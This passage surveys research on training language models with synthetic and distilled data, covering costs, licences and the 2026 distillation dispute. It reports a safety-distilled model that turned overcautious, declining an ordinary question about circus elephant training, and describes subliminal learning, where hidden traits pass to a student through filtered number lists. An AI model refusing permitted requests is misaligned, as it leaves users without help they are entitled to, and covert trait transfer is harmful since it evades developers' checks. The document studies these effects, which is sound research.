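4. The 7B model with three.
5. The 7B model with one.

The assumed ranking was often wrong for individual answers, so one filter removed evasive answers and many cases where the supposedly better answer was very short. Another kept a pair only if a reward model trained on Stack Exchange answers gave the same ranking. The remaining 13,000 pairs were used to train a new reward model, which matched human preferences 65.2% of the time. Without the first filter, the match rate fell to 55.5%, lower than the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

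The best-prompted 30B model then answered each question four times, and the new reward model chose the best answer. ALMoST is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on about 20,000 of these examples and then trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and on a test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless answer.

| Model | Author of the training answers | Helpful, honest and harmless | TruthfulQA |
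|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | InstructGPT | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| ALMoST-7B | LLaMA-30B | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | ChatGPT | 74.7 | 52.5 |

Human judges preferred ALMoST to Alpaca in 55.0% of comparisons. Against Vicuna, it won 25%, tied 25% and lost the rest. Like Dromedary, ALMoST was trained without a tuned teacher and beat a model trained on an older teacher's outputs, but not one trained on a newer teacher's.

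The 7B student learned from a larger, untuned model in its own family. Size mattered less than the prompt. When GPT-4 compared the untuned models with Alpaca, the 7B model prompted with the team's examples won 52 comparisons and lost 94, while the 30B model prompted with the older examples won 39 and lost 100. With the team's examples, the 30B model won 77 and lost 70, so it was already slightly better than Alpaca before any training.

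### Self-distillation with a constitution

On-policy self-distillation can also use written principles. The teacher copy of the model reads a safety constitution instead of a solution, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text. The trained model's answers were safer than the untrained model's in 64.5% of comparisons on one benchmark, but more helpful in only 25.0%.

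The answers had become short and formulaic. When asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model explained the methods and why animal welfare groups condemn them, but the trained model began by declining to help. The constitution made the teacher copy write short, cautious answers, and the loss function heavily penalised the student for any wording to which the teacher copy assigned a low probability.

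Wen and colleagues describe the problem with a simplified model in which an answer has two coordinates, one for risk and one for expressiveness. When an answer's risk s exceeds the limit s₀, training changes its expressiveness by about

Δ = [ρ / (1 − ρ²)] · k · (s − s₀)

where k is the strength of the safety pressure and ρ measures how far the two directions are linked. If ρ is zero, making an answer safer does not affect its expressiveness. If ρ is −0.5, the fraction is −0.67, so the same pressure also makes the answer less expressive.

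To fix this, they first tuned the teacher copy, with the constitution in its prompt, on the model's own original answers to ordinary questions and on safe answers from frontier models. The small model had rewritten the safe answers in its own words, and the team had sampled them to match its usual answer lengths. After distillation from this teacher copy, the student was safer than the untrained model in 77.8% of comparisons and more helpful in 81.3%. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 74.8 to 72.7, whereas reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered it to 57.3.

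When the team removed the self-generated answers from the teacher copy's training, the student stayed about as safe, but its MathVista score fell to 64.6. They conclude that a model's own answers help it keep its usual way of reasoning. But removing those answers also removed the ordinary questions, so the loss may partly reflect a training set with too much safety material. In either case, the model's own data preserved existing abilities but did not replace a teacher here, since frontier models supplied the examples of safe behavior.

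### Learning to make things up

Teacher data can pass on a teacher's style, caution and facts, but only as far as the examples show them. Vicuna's truthfulness probably came partly from imitating ChatGPT. Alpaca did not pick up its teacher's refusal to help with hacking, perhaps because its training instructions included few such requests. Training a student model on answers that require knowledge it lacks can also teach it to make up facts.

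Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They prompted the model many times with each question and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

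The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, therefore avoided almost all the harm. With longer training, accuracy closely followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (K / N) − 8.3 · (U / N)

where N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown ones that the model has learned. Suppose half the examples are unknown. A model that has learned only the known half scores 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%.

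The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had always got right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. This may happen because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes.

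Fifty passes is far more than most instruction tuning uses (Dromedary used one), so the effect is probably smaller in practice. The model scored higher overall after training on facts it sometimes got right (43.6%) than after training only on facts it always got right (40.5%).

By this definition, a model's own unaided answers contain no unknown facts, because the model was able to produce them. The answers can still be false, and training on false answers makes the model more likely to repeat the errors. A teacher's answers and web text can contain true facts that the student doesn't know.

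### Filtering out unfamiliar answers

One remedy is to remove teacher answers that the student would find unfamiliar. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, do this with a method called NOVA. The untrained student answers each instruction several times, and the method computes

familiarity = F_res / F_ins

F_ins measures how much the student's internal representations of its answers differ from one another. F_res is the share of the student's answers that belong to the group closest in meaning to the teacher's answer. An example therefore scores highly if the student answers consistently and agrees with the teacher. NOVA averages each example's rank on this score with its rank from a reward model that judges quality, and keeps the examples with the best average rank.

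The team tested it on Llama-3-8B with the 52,000 Alpaca instructions and GPT-4's answers to them. The table shows the trained model's factual accuracy score on biographies it wrote and its MT-Bench score on a 100-point scale.

| Training data | Factual accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

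Choosing by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions. Choosing by both familiarity and quality kept most of the accuracy gain without that loss. The model's biographies contained slightly more facts than before, so it did not gain accuracy by writing less.

Only part of the gain came from familiarity. Three other selection methods that ignore it also raised accuracy to about 47 when they kept 5% of the data, so training on fewer examples may have helped too. NOVA's familiarity score resembles fit, but it compares the meaning of answers instead of the probability of their exact wording.

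### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering training examples by their content can miss traits that they pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a teacher's traits pass to a student through unrelated data when the two share a base model. In one experiment, they told a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program removed everything except numbers, but a student trained on the lists still became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

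Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here A and B are narrow matrices, r is their rank and α scales the correction. A higher rank allows a more complex correction. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves when asked about its favourite animal, after training on numbers from a copy of itself that favoured wolves. Before this training, it did so 8.9% of the time.

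| System prompt in training and in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt in both | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's usual prompt in training, none in testing | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| A prompt calling the model ChatGPT in both | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |

The effect was usually strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, faded when the system prompt changed, and disappeared when training updated all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They call it fragile, but at 97.9% it was very strong under the right conditions. LoRA is also common. Dromedary's team used it, but only in the attention layers, whereas the effect in Qwen was concentrated in the early feedforward layers.

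A teacher from the student's own model family often suits it best, but may pass on an unwanted trait even if the developer removes every example that mentions it. The developer would need to test the teacher before generating data and test the student after training, using the system prompt from training.

Self-generated data carry a similar risk when the model writes under special instructions. In Dromedary, as in the wolf experiment, a prompted model writes the data and an unprompted copy learns from them. Dromedary does this to transfer the prompt's intended effects, but unintended effects could pass on in the same way. Without a special prompt, the writer and the student start with the same traits, so the student has no new trait to pick up, though repeated self-grading can still strengthen existing biases. The teachers in these experiments had deliberately strong obsessions, so the results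 do not show how often weaker, accidental traits pass on.

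## What each source of data costs and who may use it

Generating training data with open models can now cost a small fraction of what it costs with the strongest proprietary models, but checking the answers can cost far more than generating them. The companies that sell the strongest models also generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. In 2026 that restriction became part of a dispute between the United States and China.

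### Generating the answers

At 2024 cloud prices, the GPU time Xu and colleagues used for Magpie cost $0.12 per 1,000 examples with the 8B Llama model (206 hours for three million) and $1.10 with the 70B model (614 hours for one million). Generating the answers took about 97% of the time, since the questions are short. These prices count every example generated. If a developer keeps only 300,000 from each set, as Xu and colleagues did, the price per 1,000 rises to $1.20 with the 8B model and about $3.70 with the 70B model, before adding the cost of the filter.

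Teacher data cost more even in 2023, when the Stanford team paid OpenAI almost $500 for Alpaca's 52,000 examples, or nearly $10 per 1,000. The table below gives 2026 prices for a similar job of 50,000 answers, each 500 tokens long, to prompts of 100 tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The other two are July 2026 prices from the hosting company Groq, whose prices *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used to calculate its costs.

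| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1,040 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $650 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.29 | $0.59 | $16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 | $0.08 | $2 |

A developer who can wait for the answers may pay less. Anthropic's September rate card halves the price of work sent in batches, and the same discount would cut the Fable 5.2 job to $520. Longer reasoning raises the cost in proportion to its length. At 8,000 tokens per answer, the job would cost about $16,000 with Fable 5.2 and $240 with Qwen3-32B.

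Training is cheap by comparison. Training an 8B student for two passes over these 50,000 short examples would take about six hours on one A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. That would cost about $11 at the hourly price implied by Magpie's figures.

### Filtering can cost more than writing

Banerjee and colleagues had an 8B model write about 106,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests. Qwen3-32B then judged each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict decided which answer was better. Writing the data cost $15.56 and judging it cost $1,052.67. The judge was a larger, more expensive model, and it wrote 55 times as many tokens as the 8B model.

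The same problem affects the 50,000-answer budget. If a developer has Qwen3-32B write eight answers to each of 50,000 prompts and keeps the best one for each, a model judge has to grade 400,000 answers. The table is based on the assumption that the judge reads 800 tokens and writes 400 for each grade. Banerjee's judge also wrote about 400.

| Plan for 50,000 prompts | Writing | Checking | Total |
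|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from Claude Fable 5.2, unchecked | $1,040 | $0 | $1,040 |
| Eight answers from Qwen3-32B, checked by existing tests or an answer key | $130 | Almost $0 | $130 |
| Eight answers, each graded once by Qwen3-32B | $130 | $187 | $317 |
| Eight answers, each graded 32 times | $130 | $5,990 | $6,120 |

The open model is much cheaper than the teacher if a program can check its answers, but nearly six times as expensive if a judge grades every answer 32 times. That many grades are probably unnecessary. In Banerjee's experiment, an average of 92% of the judge's votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so three votes would usually have given the same result. Three grades per answer would bring the total to about $690.

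These totals do not show which data would train the better student. CodeQwen's tested answers worked about as well as GPT-4o's untested ones as training data, but chat data filtered by a judge could be worse than a teacher's if the judge makes errors.

Some filters only read each example and compute a score, such as its probability under a model. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) estimates that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token to read text and 6N to train on it. For a pool of P examples, from which the developer selects D and trains on them twice, the ratio is

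cost of reading / cost of training = 2NP / 12ND = P / 6D

If the same model is used to read the pool and then trained on the selection, reading takes more compute than training once the pool is over six times the size of the selection. Humpback kept about 42,000 of 502,000 pairs, so its pool was about 12 times the size of its selection, and reading it once would take twice as much compute as training.

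Careful data selection can waste money. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget. The model being trained had to be about five times the size of the model selecting the data for perplexity-based selection to be worthwhile, and about ten times the size for gradient-based selection. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that selecting data sometimes cost more than training on the whole dataset and brought only a marginal gain. Both papers count the cost of selection against a single training run, but a developer who trains many student models on the same filtered dataset can spread that cost across them.

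### Paying people instead

Banerjee and colleagues also compared synthetic preference data with data from people who chose between answers. They estimated that each human-labelled example would cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000. Synthetic examples cost about one cent each for everyday requests and two cents for summaries. At these prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for everyday requests.

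The team trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers and then on the preferences. With budgets of $100 to $1,000, synthetic data always did at least as well as human data. On everyday requests, two of the three models did better with human data only when the team spent $13,000 on it. On summaries, human data still did worse at that budget. Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with the best synthetic set.

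Small amounts of human data could do harm. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover. The benefits of synthetic data soon levelled off, and Olmo-3-7B's win rate on everyday requests even fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone.

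The conclusions held for any price of human data between $1.00 and $1.60, but a model judge scored the results, and it may have favoured answers that another model judge had selected. The human datasets also differed greatly in quality, and the one based on Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training.

### Equal spending on a weak and a strong model

A larger model's data can look better because the experimenter used more compute to generate it. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues used about the same compute for both models, taking three solutions from Gemma2-9B for every one from Gemma2-27B.

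Students trained on the 9B model's data still did better on the MATH benchmark when the team increased both budgets tenfold, to thirty solutions per problem from the 9B model and ten from the larger one. Their relative gains were 2% to 5.8%, slightly less than with the smaller budget.

With the larger budget, the 9B model's lead in problems solved shrank from 11% to 6%, but its lead in distinct correct solutions per problem grew from 86% to 125%. These leads outweighed its more frequent errors in reasoning. To find out what helped, the team kept only one correct solution per problem from the thirty samples. Students trained on this set did worse than those trained on all the correct solutions but better than those trained on data with a single sample per problem, so solving more problems and having more varied solutions both helped.

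Google has not published the sizes of its Gemini 1.5 models, so the team matched them by price instead. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost $10.50 from Pro and $0.30 from Flash. The table shows the relative improvement of three Gemma students when trained on Flash's data rather than Pro's.

| Solutions per problem | Cost relative to Pro | Problems solved | Gain, 7B student | Gain, 9B student | Gain, 27B student |
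|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from Pro | 1 | 61.1% | | | |
| 5 from Flash | 0.14 | 69% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| 35 from Flash | 1 | 81% | 31.6% | 14.4% | 10.9% |

Flash's data was better even at a seventh of the price. Without an answer key to filter out wrong solutions, more samples are not always better. With unfiltered data, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones. In programming tests, the cheaper model's advantage also depended on the setting.

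Later tests gave similarly mixed results. *Syntriever* (2025) trained search models on data from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's data worked better on a medical test, but GPT-4o's preferences worked better in a second stage of training. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B wrote more accurate data than a smaller model from the student's own family. The smaller model was still the better source, which the paper attributes to its data fitting the student better. Using the smaller model also cut the compute for generating data by 63% to 77%.

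The price gap has widened since the Gemini test, when one output token from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. One output token from Claude Fable 5.2 costs as much as 68 from Qwen3-32B. However, 68 answers from Qwen are not necessarily worth more than one from Claude, because further samples add nothing if Qwen cannot solve the problem at all.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A developer with a strong teacher can also save on training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, both starting from an 8B model that Alibaba had already trained on teacher outputs.

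| Further training | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the GPU time. It also raised the share of AIME24 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. So the model seems to have learned from distillation to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

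This comparison favours a developer who already has the teacher, because someone first had to pay to train it. On-policy distillation takes less GPU time than reinforcement learning, but it can need far more than ordinary tuning on stored solutions. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ordinary tuning took about a fifteenth of the GPU time of on-policy distillation or less, and recovered as much of the teachers' improvement.

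### Terms of service and licences

Companies that sell access to a model usually forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms already included this rule when the Stanford team made Alpaca, which is one reason the team allowed only non-commercial use. Anthropic has a similar rule, so a developer would need permission to use the Claude plans priced above to train a competing assistant. These terms are a contract with the customer, who can lose the account or be sued for breaking them. It is less clear how they apply to someone who downloads outputs that a customer has published.

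Open-weight models come with licences, which differ in what they allow:

- Apache 2.0 permits commercial use and does not restrict training on a model's outputs. Banerjee and colleagues list Qwen3-32B, Olmo-3-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models under this licence.
- Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its outputs, but a model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama".
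- The earlier licence for Llama 3, whose models wrote the original Magpie data, forbade using outputs to improve language models outside the Llama 3 family.

Material used in the prompts can also restrict how the synthetic data may be used. Banerjee's team generated its data with an openly licensed model but plans to release it only for non-commercial research, because the prompts used character descriptions from a dataset with the same restriction.

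### The distillation dispute of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to systematically collect model outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic alleges that the companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and tool use, and that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

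Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use on their own models. But it accuses three companies of breaking its terms and regional restrictions, and says the resulting models may lack safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In July, the US Treasury Secretary threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, according to *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026).

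In a joint advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. OpenAI has made its own allegation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (30 September 2026).

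The day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

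Some of the disagreement is about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) described a debate over where standard industry practice begins, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. A common objection is that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. This weakens the moral case against the Chinese companies, but it does not settle whether they broke a contract.

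It is also unclear how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The alleged volumes are tiny beside a pretraining dataset but large enough to matter for instruction tuning, since s1 changed a model's reasoning with 1,000 examples. Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that model came out in September 2025.

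Stan reports that in 2023 ByteDance's founder banned its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. Models from several smaller companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance's. Distillation may have helped these companies, but they differ from ByteDance in many other ways.

### What tighter access means for smaller developers

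The defences aimed at large companies also affect universities and start-ups. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, and is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect illicit distillation. A researcher flagged by mistake could unknowingly collect weakened data and wrongly conclude that the teacher was poor.

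A change of model causes less trouble when the user is told about it. According to the cost-management company Finout, Claude Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The researcher can then discard the weaker model's answers, but may be left with too few from the intended teacher.

Open models avoid these problems. Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models so that they could count every token, keep the same version throughout the study and let others repeat it. Developers worried about sanctions on Chinese companies can choose an open teacher from a US organisation, such as gpt-oss-20b.

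Restrictions on proprietary models could also affect developers who never use them. Many of the best teachers in published experiments are Chinese open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the US allegations are right, models like these got some of their ability from American models, and cutting off that source could make future open teachers weaker or delay their release.
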